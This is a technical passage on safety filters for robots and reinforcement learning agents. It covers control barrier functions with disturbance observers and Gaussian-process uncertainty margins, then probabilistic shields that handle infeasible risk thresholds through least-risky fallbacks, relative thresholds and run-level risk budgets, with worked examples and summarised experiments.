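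With Fikri's parameters, the two tilt limits permit torques between −0.264 and 0.264 N·m when the robot is upright and at rest with no disturbance. Each newton added to the disturbance bound moves both ends of this interval inwards by 0.085 N·m, so they meet at a bound of about 3.1 N. With a bound of 12 N, a possible push in one direction requires a torque of at least 0.758 N·m, and a possible push in the other requires at least 0.758 N·m the opposite way. No single torque meets both requirements, so a filter with this fixed bound has an empty permitted set even when the robot is upright and at rest, however strong its motor is.

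To remedy this, Fikri estimates the disturbance with a disturbance observer, which compares the robot's measured motion with the model's prediction and also computes a bound on the estimate's error. The filter then has to allow only for that error. When the robot is upright, the bound settles at the disturbance's maximum rate of change divided by the observer's gain, which is 65/120 = 0.54 N, compared with 12 N for the full disturbance. Away from that position, model errors add to the bound.

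The test applied disturbances of up to 12 N under a torque limit of 1.18 N·m, with 16 combinations of model errors. The filter with the observer always had a permitted torque, but at the worst moment it needed at least 1.173 N·m, leaving a reserve of 0.007 N·m. With exact values for the disturbance and the model error, the reserve would have been 0.054 N·m, so uncertainty had used up most of it. Fikri then replaced the linear simulation with the robot's nonlinear equations, whose extra terms the error bound did not cover. The filter ran out of permitted torques in 8 of the 16 cases, between 1.8 and 2.6 seconds into the run. An operator could also treat such a failure as a sign that the assumed bounds are wrong.

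### Learned dynamics and margins that grow with the input

Designers who lack a good model can learn the missing part from data, often with a Gaussian process. For each query, this regression model gives a predicted mean and a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. The standard deviation is small near the training data and grows farther away.

In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) use a Gaussian process to learn a single number, the error in the model's prediction of how fast h changes. They measure this error by comparing the observed and predicted changes in h over a short interval. Under an assumption about the unknown function's smoothness, the true error lies within β standard deviations of the predicted mean with high probability, where β depends on the amount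 of data and the chosen confidence level. The filter subtracts β standard deviations from the predicted value of the constraint and requires the result to be non-negative.

This margin depends on the input. If the designer does not know a car's mass, the effect of braking is uncertain, and braking twice as hard doubles that uncertainty. Castañeda and colleagues choose a Gaussian process whose mean is linear in the input and whose variance is quadratic in it, which gives the constraint

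‖z + Qu‖ ≤ c + g·u

The right side is the predicted value of the constraint, where c is the part that does not depend on the input and g is the effect per unit of input. The left side is the margin, where z is the uncertainty present even without an input and Q is the uncertainty about the input's effect. This is a second-order cone constraint, and standard software solves such problems quickly. In the simulation, each solution took 7.4 milliseconds on average.

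For example, suppose the braking robot is at h = 0, where 0.3 m/s² of the margin comes from unknown slopes and friction, and the data leave a fraction φ of the commanded braking a uncertain. If these two errors are uncorrelated, the constraint is √(0.3² + (φa)²) ≤ a − 1.5.

| Share of braking in doubt (φ) | Least braking that satisfies the constraint | Possible with a limit of 2 m/s²? |
|---|---|---|
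| 0 | 1.80 m/s² | Yes |
| 0.2 | 2.00 m/s² | Only with full braking |
| 0.5 | 3.06 m/s² | No |
| 0.9 | 15.0 m/s² | No |
| 1 or more | None | No |

If φ is 1 or more, braking harder increases the required margin at least as much as the predicted benefit, so even unlimited braking would not satisfy the constraint. A fixed disturbance bound never has this effect because it does not grow with braking.

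### The exact feasibility condition

Castañeda and colleagues proved when the constraint has a solution. Let C be the covariance matrix of the Gaussian process's estimates of c and g, let M = QᵀQ − gᵀg, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of M. With a single input, λ is simply Q's squared length minus g². A permitted input exists if and only if

[c g] C⁻¹ [c g]ᵀ ≥ β²

and one of these conditions holds:

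- λ < 0
- λ > 0 and c − g M⁻¹(Qᵀz − gᵀc) ≥ 0
- λ = 0 and c − g (QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀz > 0

The inequality with β² compares the size of the prediction with its uncertainty. It fails when the data are too poor to support a definite conclusion about the constraint. It can hold even when the model predicts a violation with high confidence, so the theorem also needs the other conditions.

When λ is negative, the predicted benefit of a larger input grows faster than the margin in some direction, so a large enough input in that direction always satisfies the constraint. When λ is positive, the margin grows faster in every direction, so only moderate inputs can satisfy the constraint, and the robot must already be comfortably safe without them. When λ is zero, benefit and margin grow equally fast in the best direction, and the predicted value of the constraint must be positive at the input with the least uncertainty.

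In the braking example, λ is φ² − 1. With φ = 1.2, α = 1 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the permitted set is empty wherever h is below 1.11 m. Farther from the wall, the filter lets the robot coast, so the robot can enter this region. The theorem does not rule this out because it concerns feasibility "pointwise", in each state separately.

It also leaves out actuator limits. A negative λ guarantees that some input satisfies the constraint, but that input may be far more than the robot can produce, like the 15 m/s² in the table. The probabilistic error bound holds only for inputs in a bounded set. For a real robot, λ < 0 is therefore a useful quick check, but the filter still has to find an input that satisfies the constraint within the actuator limits.

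### From simulated cars to flying robots

Castañeda and colleagues tested their filter in 2021 on a simulated cruise control. The car had a target speed of 24 m/s but was following another car driving at 14 m/s, and had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. Its true mass was 3,300 kg, but the model assumed 1,650 kg, so braking had half the expected effect. A filter that relied on this model broke the distance rule after about seven seconds. The researchers trained a first Gaussian process on data from that run. They then repeated the simulation, stopping each run when the filter's constraint had no solution and adding the new data. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the filter kept the car safe for the whole run. In every earlier run with the learned model, the constraint stopped having a solution before the car became unsafe. A car on a road can't end the run at that moment. *Learning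 Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) proposes an algorithm that gathers the missing data during the run instead.

*Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (Aali and Liu, 2024) extended the constraint and its feasibility analysis to limits on position. These are harder to handle because a force changes the speed first and the position only later, so errors in several derivatives of h enter the constraint. In simulations, with 119 data points for a cruise control and 174 for a car's suspension, the filter kept both systems within limits that they exceeded under the uncorrected model.

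Many later methods avoid the growing margin by assuming that the control input's effect is known exactly. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) describes this assumption as common in barrier methods with learned dynamics. The assumption suits wind or friction, which act regardless of what the motors do, but not an unknown payload, which changes how strongly the robot responds to every command.

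Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, make this assumption and update the model every millisecond. To keep the computation fast, they always store 100 data points, half for accuracy near the current state and half for accuracy elsewhere. In their simulation of a wheeled robot among obstacles, the robot reached its goals with the updated error bound but not with the initial one, which made the filter intervene constantly. Their settings imply an initial bound of about 1,000 m/s² on the unknown acceleration, which no motor could counter. The filter still had a solution because it had no actuator limit and included a slack variable, which relaxes the constraint in exchange for a penalty.

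*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that learns the unknown part of the dynamics in flight. A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in real wind of 7.6 m/s. The filter computed an input 100 times per second, while the error bound changed ten times per second and the network changed twice per second. Here too the unknown part depends only on the state, so the margin does not grow with the input.

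The error bound comes from conformal prediction, which takes a high quantile of the network's recent errors. Each error's weight falls by a constant factor with every new sample. The method also reserves some weight for an infinitely large error, because the next error could exceed all earlier ones. At 95% confidence and a factor of 0.99, the bound is infinite until 22 samples are available, and no input satisfies the constraint while it is infinite. With a factor of 0.9, the bound stays infinite however many samples arrive, because the reserved weight never falls below 10%. A designer who wants to discount data from old wind conditions that quickly has to accept a confidence level below 90%.

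## Choosing the least risky action when none meets the threshold

At the junction, the robust shield permits no action, but the robot still has to leave. The shield can let it take the action with the lowest risk, even though that risk exceeds the threshold. Many shields for MDPs do this in some form. The robot then always has an action to take, but the shield no longer limits its risk. It only compares the available actions, and its choice depends on how it measures risk.

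### The two-case rule

Galesloot and colleagues mention the rule in a remark on how they handle infeasible thresholds in practice. Brorholt and colleagues make it part of the definition of their shield:

permitted set in s = all actions a with r(s, a, h) ≤ θ, if there is at least one

permitted set in s = all actions a with r(s, a, h) ≤ v(s, h) + κ, otherwise

The second line is the least-risky fallback, which allows every action whose risk is within a margin κ of the lowest risk, v(s, h). A robust shield uses worst-case risks in both lines, and an optimistic shield uses best-case risks.

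With κ = 0, the shield allows only the safest action, or several if they tie. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prescribes this version. A positive κ leaves the policy some choice. Because a learned policy chooses by reward, it will tend to take the riskier actions within the margin whenever those bring more reward.

Brorholt and colleagues use θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01 by default. Galesloot and colleagues set κ to 0.01 in Pacman, 0.02 in Frozen Lake and 0.05 in the random MDPs. In Pacman θ is also 0.01, so the fallback can allow actions with twice the threshold risk even when the safest action barely exceeds the threshold. For Wet Chicken, their paper lists κ as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another. At 0.5, the fallback would block very little.

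The rule's risk limit also jumps at the threshold. With θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, the limit is 0.05 when the safest action has risk 0.049, but 0.061 when the safest action has risk 0.051. The policy may therefore take riskier actions in a slightly more dangerous state. Setting κ to 0 removes the jump.

### Thresholds relative to the safest action

Jansen and colleagues designed their shield so that the permitted set could never be empty. They argued that fixed thresholds suit environments with chance badly, because in some states every action carries a large risk and one of them is still much safer than the others. Their δ-shield permits an action if

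δ · r(s, a) ≤ v(s)

This δ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the error probability δ of the confidence intervals. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. The shield always allows the safest action, so it doesn't change the lowest achievable risk in any state.

An additive variant limits the difference instead of the ratio, so an action passes if r(s, a) ≤ v(s) + κ. The least-risky fallback is an additive relative threshold that applies only where no action passes the test against θ.

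*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes another version, in which an action passes if its probability of staying safe is at least λ times that of the safest available action. If λ = 0.6 and the safest action has a probability of 0.75, the cut-off is 0.45, which allows a risk of up to 0.55. An absolute threshold with the same λ would allow a risk of only up to 0.40. When no action passes the absolute test, *Towards Responsible AI* recommends the safest actions.

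These rules behave very differently as a state becomes more dangerous. The table gives the largest risk each one permits:

| Lowest available risk | Two-case rule (θ = 0.05, κ = 0.01) | Additive (κ = 0.05) | Multiplicative (δ = 0.5) | Ratio of safety probabilities (λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
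| 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.62 |

The multiplicative form becomes more lenient as the lowest available risk rises. Once that risk reaches δ, the shield allows every action, including one that is certain to fail.

Jansen and colleagues tested their δ-shield with a 10-step horizon while an agent learned to play Pac-Man over 300 episodes. A game ended when Pac-Man collected all the dots (500 points) or a ghost caught him (−500 points).

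| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In the warehouse, shielding the robot at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%. In the largest Pac-Man maze, however, the ghosts still caught Pac-Man in practically every game, even with the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ahead 10 steps is not enough to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts. The shield permitted an action at every step of those games, including the steps that led to Pac-Man being surrounded.

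### Danger and ignorance at the junction

At the junction, the fallback compares worst-case risks of 0.088 for the aisle, 0.116 for creeping and 0.21 for the ramp. With κ = 0.01, the limit is 0.098, so the robot must take the aisle. With κ = 0.03, the limit is 0.118, so the robot may also creep.

The trials suggest that creeping is the better choice. The aisle failed 70 times in 1,000 trials, and creeping never failed in 30. If creeping failed as often as the aisle, the probability of 30 straight successes would be 0.93³⁰, or about 0.11. Suppose that, before the trials, every failure rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. After 30 successes, the probability that creeping fails less than 7% of the time is about 0.89, and its expected failure rate is 1/32, or about 0.03. The fallback still picks the aisle because an action's worst-case risk depends on both its estimated failure rate and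 the uncertainty in that estimate, and the aisle's estimate is less uncertain after far more trials.

A larger κ does not separate the two. An option that had failed 96 times in 1,000 trials would also have a worst-case risk of about 0.116, so κ = 0.03 would allow both creeping and that option, even though that option's failure rate is well established and higher than the aisle's.

Eleven more successful trials of creeping would lower its worst-case risk to 0.086 and rank it ahead of the aisle. With a small κ, however, the early ranking can become permanent, because the robot never creeps and so never runs those trials, while each trip down the aisle narrows the aisle's interval further.

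Brorholt and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation where an aircraft must keep a minimum vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The agent found an imperfect route early and visited its states often, which narrowed their intervals and made them look safer than unexplored ones. The robust shield, which relied mostly on the fallback there, then kept the agent on that route even though a safer one may have existed. The final policy had an 8.3% chance of an unsafe episode, with θ set to 0.05.

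Other ways of measuring risk give a different ranking at the junction:

| Option | Worst case | Observed failure rate | Smoothed estimate (α = 5) | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep | 0.116 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Aisle | 0.088 | 0.07 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| Ramp | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.163 | 0.10 |

If the shield judges actions by observed failure rate or by best case, creeping meets the threshold and the shield never needs the fallback. Although the smoothed estimate is a point estimate, it again ranks the aisle first, because smoothing shifts the estimate most for the action with the fewest trials and so makes creeping look riskier than its record suggests. This may explain another result from Brorholt and colleagues. In their "antlion" environment, an ant must walk around a predator to reach a goal. With a shield based on smoothed estimates and a smoothing constant of 10, the agent almost never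 left the area around its starting point, while agents with robust interval shields reached the goal.

Ranking actions by their best-case risk has the opposite fault of favoring untried ones. An untried action has a risk interval from 0 to 1, so its best-case risk is 0 and it ranks above an action that failed once in 100,000 trials. This ranking is useful in a simulator, where failures do little harm and the agent needs to explore, but it is a poor way to choose an action for a robot in danger.

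For a single forced choice, the natural criterion is the expected failure rate, which here is lowest for creeping. The one advantage of ranking by worst case is that it gives the designer the lowest upper bound on risk that the data can support.

### What the fallback still guarantees

The theorem of Galesloot and colleagues does not cover the fallback, but a weaker guarantee holds. If the interval MDP contains the true model, every action the fallback admits has a true risk of at most the lowest worst-case risk plus κ. At the junction with κ = 0, this bound is 0.088. The shield can compute and report the bound, but the designer cannot choose it in advance.

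κ also does not limit how much risk the robot could have avoided, because it is a margin between worst-case risks, and the true risks can differ by much more. If creeping never fails and the aisle fails 7% of the time, taking the aisle adds 0.07 of avoidable risk, even with κ = 0.

A positive κ can also raise the risk of actions the shield has already allowed. The shield let the robot leave the depot at a worst-case risk of 0.044, which assumed that the robot would take the aisle if it reached the junction. With κ = 0.03, the robot may creep instead, which raises the worst-case risk of leaving the depot to 0.5 × 0.116 = 0.058, above θ.

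Over a long run, such excesses add up. If the model is exact and the risks cover all the remaining steps, then

probability of a violation = v(s₀) + expected total of r(sₜ, aₜ) − v(sₜ) over all steps t

Here s₀ is the initial state, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Each term is the extra risk the agent accepts by not taking the safest action. Heck and colleagues use the same differences to define the "incurred risk" of a run. A relative threshold limits the size of each term but not the number of terms, so over n steps the additive form guarantees only that the total stays below v(s₀) + nκ.

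Suppose a robot must cross 20 zones. In each one it can take a slow route that fails with probability 0.01 or a fast route that fails with probability 0.02. Taking the slow route everywhere gives a risk of 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, so with θ = 0.05 no action meets the threshold at the start. Choosing the fast route in one zone adds at most 0.01 to the risk of the remaining run, so with κ = 0.01 the fallback permits it every time. A policy that prefers speed can then take the fast route everywhere, which raises the total risk to 0.33.

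The jump at the threshold also occurs here. With six or more zones left, no action meets the threshold, so the fallback applies and allows the fast route. With five left, the slow route has a risk of 0.049 and meets the threshold, so the shield blocks the fast route, whose risk is 0.059. With four or fewer left, the fast route meets the threshold as well. The shield therefore blocks the fast route in one of the run's 20 zones, which is no more dangerous than the others.

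### Tests with exact models

Heck and colleagues measured how far δ-shields can exceed a run-level limit when the model is exactly right. Their benchmarks were a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power-management problem where a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In each, some policy avoids all violations, so the lowest risk from the initial state is 0. They ran each benchmark with three agents (one greedy for reward, one trained to be cautious and one choosing at random) and three run-level limits.

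The limits were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 elsewhere. For the greedy agent, the probabilities of a violation were:

| Benchmark | No shield | Additive, strictest limit | Additive, middle limit | Additive, loosest limit | Multiplicative, all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.000 |
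| Small drone task | 0.240 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.240 | 0.000 |
| Large drone task | 0.912 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.139 | 0.000 |

In the power-management benchmark, the additive shield permitted every action under all three limits, so the agent behaved as if it had no shield. Each action it chose was within the permitted margin of the safest one. Since v(s₀) is 0, the whole 0.479 comes from the added risk of choosing actions other than the safest. An excess of 0.01 on each of 48 steps would be enough to produce it.

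The additive shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of benchmark, agent and limit. It permitted every action in 12 combinations, and in 10 others it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no risk. Heck and colleagues describe the margin δ as hard to tune, and these results show that a small change in it can take the shield from blocking every risk to blocking nothing. They build another kind of shield from recorded runs, checking after each addition that the run-level limit still holds, and these shields kept the greedy agent within every limit.

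The multiplicative shield had no violations because it permitted only zero-risk actions. If v(s) = 0, the condition δ · r(s, a) ≤ v(s) requires r(s, a) = 0 for any positive δ, however much risk the designer is willing to accept. The lowest risk in the next state is then also 0, so the same restriction applies at every later step. In the corridor, this left the greedy agent with only 2% of its choices, compared with 77% in the power-management benchmark.

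A small amount of unavoidable risk would change this. Suppose the run-level limit is 0.1 and the agent can choose between actions with risks 0.1 and 0.14. With δ = 0.5, the multiplicative shield permits the riskier action because 0.5 × 0.14 is less than 0.1, after which no later behaviour can keep the run within its limit. Heck and colleagues prove that such an MDP exists for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1. They also construct the reverse case, where the δ-shield blocks an action even though no policy can exceed the limit.

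These tests cover relative thresholds that apply in every state. Heck and colleagues did not test the two-case rule, which applies its relative threshold only when no action meets θ. It would probably have done better in these benchmarks, because the agents start in states with zero-risk actions, where θ would have applied first. When its fallback is active, it has the same weakness as the additive shield.

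### When the least risky action is good enough

The robot must do something, and if the model is exact and κ is 0, no other rule achieves a lower probability of a violation from the current state than choosing the safest action. This choice adds nothing to the sum of excess risks, so any remaining risk is unavoidable or comes from earlier steps.

The reply is weaker when κ is positive, since the shield then permits actions that are worse than the best one according to the model. It is even weaker when the intervals are wide, because "best" then means "best in the worst case". As in the junction example, an action can then rank best only because it has been tried more often.

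The ranking gives no guidance in states where all actions are about equally risky. If a car can no longer stop before an obstacle, its collision risk is 1 whether it brakes or accelerates, so the fallback permits both. Braking would make the crash less severe, but a shield that only counts violations does not account for severity. Missing data can also cause this problem, because if every action could lead to an unsafe state and the agent has tried none of them, all their worst-case risks are close to 1 and the fallback permits them all. A robust shield with this rule can therefore permit the most actions where it has the least information.

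The fallback is also limited to the actions in the model. If the designer left out the option to stop and call an operator, the shield will never select it, even when it is the safest option. Adding such an action helps only if its own risk is low and well established. Stopping may be safe for a robot in a warehouse aisle, for example, but not for a car on a motorway.

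## Spreading a risk budget over the whole run

The robot at the junction has no permitted action because the shield applies its limit of 0.05 to that state on its own. Suppose the designer instead sets a limit of p = 0.05 for the whole run. Half of all runs never reach the junction and finish without risk, so each of the others can carry a risk of 0.10. The aisle's worst-case risk is 0.088, so the robot can take it. The robot can also creep with probability x and otherwise take the aisle. Its worst-case risk is then 0.116x + 0.088(1 − x), which stays within 0.10 as long as x is at most about 0.43.

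The 0.10 is the violation budget at the junction, the largest probability of a later violation that the shield may accept. A shield that tracks this budget can permit actions in states where a fixed threshold permits none.

### Passing the budget from state to state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built such a shield for MDPs with known probabilities. In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended it to robust MDPs, which have a set of possible distributions for each state and action. An MDP with known probabilities is the special case where each set contains one distribution, so the same description covers both shields.

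The shield needs a number B(s) for every state, which is an upper bound on the lowest worst-case risk available there. B is 1 in unsafe states. In every other state, some action a must satisfy

largest value of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · B(s′) over all possible distributions T ≤ B(s)

One step of the worst-case recursion must not increase B anywhere. The exact worst-case risk meets this condition, but the usual way of computing it starts from 0 and approaches the answer from below. Stopping early gives values that are too low, and a shield based on them could exceed its limit. The 2025 shield therefore uses interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

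During the run, the shield stores a budget y, which starts at p. At each step the agent chooses an action a and also a budget y(s′) for every next state s′. The shield permits the combination if

B(s′) ≤ y(s′) ≤ 1 for every next state s′

largest value of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · y(s′) over all possible distributions T ≤ y

The agent may also choose at random between actions, in which case the left side of the second condition is an average over them. After the step, the budget assigned to the state that occurred becomes the current budget. At the depot, the agent can assign 0.10 to the junction and 0 to the risk-free branch, since 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

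This rule limits how often an agent can accept extra risk. The robot that must cross 20 zones, for example, can take a slow route (risk 0.01) or a fast one (risk 0.02) in each zone. With p = 0.2, if it takes the fast route in the first two zones and survives, its budget falls to 0.167. This is still enough for the remaining 18 zones, which carry a risk of at least 0.165. Taking the fast route again would leave a budget of 0.150 for the last 17 zones, where the risk is at least 0.157, so the shield blocks the fast route in the third zone. The least-risky fallback with κ = 0.01 let the same robot take the fast route almost everywhere.

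### Why an allowed choice always exists

If B(s₀) ≤ p, the current budget y is at least B(s) at every step. By the condition on B, there is always an action whose worst-case average of B over the next states is at most B(s), and therefore at most y. The shield permits the agent to take that action and assign each next state s′ a budget of exactly B(s′). Whatever the agent chooses, the shield only accepts budgets of at least B(s′), so the same argument applies at the next step.

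The proof of safety uses the same budgets. The second condition means that the budget never increases on average, whichever distributions in the model's sets are the true ones. In an unsafe state the budget must be 1, because B is 1 there. If a run reaches an unsafe state with probability q, such runs alone contribute q × 1 to the average budget, which cannot exceed its starting value p, so q is at most p.

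One action leads to the icy staircase with probability 0.04. With p = 0.05, the robot can take this action only if it assigns a budget of 1 to the ice, which leaves at most 0.01/0.96, or about 0.0104, for the safe floor. If the robot lands on the ice, the shield permits every action because the budget there is 1. If it lands on the floor, it has about a fifth of its original budget left. The permitted set is never empty because the shield budgets for the ice before the robot can reach it.

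### What a run-level limit leaves unprotected

A run-level limit applies to the average risk over everything that could happen from the start, so the risk in a particular state can be much higher than the limit. A person standing at the junction faces a risk of up to 0.10, twice the limit of 0.05. If the robot reaches a state with probability 0.01, giving that state a budget of 1 uses only a fifth of the limit. The shield then permits an action there that is certain to cause a violation, even when a risk-free action is available.

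The least-risky fallback with κ = 0 would choose the safe alternative in that state. A budget shield leaves the choice to the agent, and an agent that earns more reward from risky actions has a reason to use the whole budget. Designers who care about the risk to people in particular places could combine the two limits, but a limit in each state could again leave some states with no allowed action.

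Randomised choices raise a similar issue. With a budget of 0.10 at the junction, the robot may take the ramp about 10% of the time and the aisle otherwise. This meets the limit on average over many runs, but in a run where the robot takes the ramp, the worst-case risk is 0.21.

### When no shield can be built

The designer cannot build the shield if the bound at the start, B(s₀), exceeds p. If B is the exact worst-case risk, then no policy meets the limit under every model in the set. If B is only an upper bound, a more precise calculation may still give a bound no greater than p.

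At the depot, the worst-case risk is 0.044, so a limit of 0.05 is feasible and a limit of 0.04 is not. Fifteen more trials of creeping without a failure would lower the worst-case risk of creeping to just below 0.08, which would make 0.04 feasible too. Uncertainty about the route can also raise the risk. If the designer knows only that the robot reaches the junction with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case risk at the depot rises to 0.6 × 0.088 = 0.053, and a limit of 0.05 becomes infeasible.

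The failure now occurs before the robot leaves, when the designer can still collect more data, change the route or accept a higher limit. With a fixed threshold, it would occur at the junction. However, a single dangerous or poorly explored part of the model can prevent the whole deployment if every route passes through it.

Because the shield always leaves the agent a choice, a lack of permitted actions can no longer serve as a warning that the model is wrong. The agent assigns budgets of at least B to all states in the model, including those that cannot come next under the model. If the robot reaches one of them anyway, the shield still permits actions, although its safety guarantee no longer holds.

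### Tests with known models

The 2025 experiments covered six tasks with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The tasks included gridworlds with bombs or lava and a Pacman game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The shield needed the exact probabilities of all events relevant to safety.

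Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that the shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training and earned more reward than two common methods that train the agent to respect a constraint without a shield. The shielded agents usually learned only slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. They learned much more slowly in the two lava tasks, because the unshielded agent went straight across the lava while the shielded one had to find a safe way round.

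### Tests with learned models

The 2026 study asked what happens when the probabilities come from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and computed intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. They compared four shields:

- one with the true probabilities
- one that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities
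- a robust shield that knew which transitions were possible
- a robust shield that had to learn this from the data, given a minimum transition probability

The six tasks were two versions each of Pacman, media streaming, and a gridworld with bombs. In media streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty without using the fast download rate too often.

With few samples, the researchers could not always build the robust shields. In a Pacman variant where the agent's moves sometimes go wrong, for example, the intervals were so wide that the bound at the start exceeded the limit. The robust shields they could build met the limit. These shields earned less reward than the shield with the true probabilities, but the gap narrowed with more samples.

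The shield based on observed frequencies was available at every sample size and often earned high rewards, but it frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples. This is expected when a shield ignores estimation error, because an agent that seeks reward can exploit any action whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

The experiments are better evidence for how the shields compare than for their exact safety levels. Each setting used three random seeds, and each safety measurement used 15 evaluation episodes. In standard Pacman the limit was 0.05. A policy that violated safety in 10% of runs, twice the limit, would still have about a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. In four of the six tasks the limit was 0.5, far higher than most physical applications would allow. The main evidence that the robust shields are safe is therefore the proof, which still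 leaves a 5% chance that the intervals computed from the data miss the true model. When both the data and the run are treated as random, the guaranteed bound on the probability of a violation in Pacman is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

The theory allows a separate budget for every next state, but choosing them all is a large decision problem. The software instead adds the same margin m to every B(s′) and makes m as large as the current budget permits. At the depot, m = 0.006, so the junction receives 0.094 instead of 0.10, and the branch without risk receives 0.006 that it cannot use. As a result, the robot may creep only about 21% of the time, instead of 43%. If the agent proposes a mix of actions that is too risky even with m = 0, the software replaces it with a safe mix computed in advance.

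*ProSh* (2025) applies the budget idea without a model of the environment. It uses a cost estimate learned during training in place of B. This avoids listing states and transitions, but the protection depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

### Why a safe shield must block some safe policies

A budget shield needs more from the agent than an action, and Heck and colleagues show why some extra information is necessary. They consider shields with access to the model, the states visited so far and the agent's choices in those states, including the probabilities of any random choices. They use a small example to show why no such shield can always make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

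Suppose a robot enters either a left or a right room, each with probability 0.5. In each room it can work normally without risk or take a shortcut that always causes a violation. The probability of a violation over the whole run must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the left room is safe, as is one that takes it only in the right room, because each causes a violation with probability 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in both rooms always causes a violation, so it is unsafe.

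Suppose the robot is in the left room and about to take the shortcut. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it changes the first policy, which was already safe. If the shield permits the shortcut, it must block the one in the right room to make the third policy safe, but that changes the second policy, which was also safe. The shield cannot tell these policies apart because the robot has visited only one room, and they differ in what it would have done in the other.

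The same argument works for smaller limits. For p = 0.05, the robot enters each room with probability 0.05 and otherwise finishes safely. The proof does not involve estimation error or limited computing power, so better data cannot remove the conflict.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is safe and permits every safe policy if B is the exact worst-case risk. This is consistent with the argument above because their agent assigns budgets to both rooms before it enters either, which supplies the missing information about what it would do elsewhere. The first policy assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and the second does the reverse. An agent cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would exceed 0.5.

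This makes the method easiest to use with an agent that learns to choose budgets during training. For a finished policy that only outputs actions, someone must first calculate its risk in each situation and use the results as budgets.

If B is not exact, the shield may interfere with some safe policies. Let d be the largest difference between B and the exact worst-case risk in any state. For every safe policy, there is a permitted one that produces the same run with probability at least 1 − ε, where

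ε = d / (d + p − B(s₀))

At the start, the permitted policy switches to the safest behaviour with probability ε, which frees enough of the risk budget to cover the error in B. At the depot, where p is 0.05 and B(s₀) is 0.044, an error of d = 0.001 gives ε = 0.14. Small calculation errors therefore matter most when the limit is barely feasible.

### Shields that use only the history

Heck and colleagues also designed shields that don't need the agent to supply budgets. These shields all start from an exact model in which at least one safe policy exists, and they always permit the safest actions, so at least one action is always available. They differ in their assumptions about the paths the agent did not take.

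The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all other paths. It adds up the extra risk along the current path, weighting each term by the probability of reaching that point:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(path up to step t) · [r(sₜ, aₜ) − v(sₜ)]

The shield permits a choice if this total is at most p − v(s₀). It never changes a safe policy, but it doesn't make every policy safe. In the room example, the shortcut has an incurred risk of 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 in either room. The shield permits both shortcuts, and every run ends in a violation.

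The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on every other path. It permits a risky choice only after the agent has made enough safe choices on the current path to guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit even then. This makes every policy safe, but in the room example the shield blocks both shortcuts when it could safely permit one.

Both assumptions become more extreme as runs get longer. With many random outcomes, any particular path soon has a tiny probability, so risky choices add almost nothing to the incurred risk and safe choices add almost no credit. The optimistic shield then tends to permit nearly everything, while the pessimistic shield tends to permit almost nothing beyond the safest actions.

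### Building a shield from recorded choices

A third design avoids both extremes by deciding in advance which risks to permit. It starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices. For each one, it calculates the violation probability of the most dangerous policy the shield would permit if that choice were added. It adds the choice if this probability is at most p and permanently excludes it otherwise.

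In the room example, the shield permits the shortcut that comes first in the log but not the other. An unimportant early choice can therefore use up risk budget that a more useful later one would need. With enough data, the shield approaches a state where it cannot permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. There are usually many such states.

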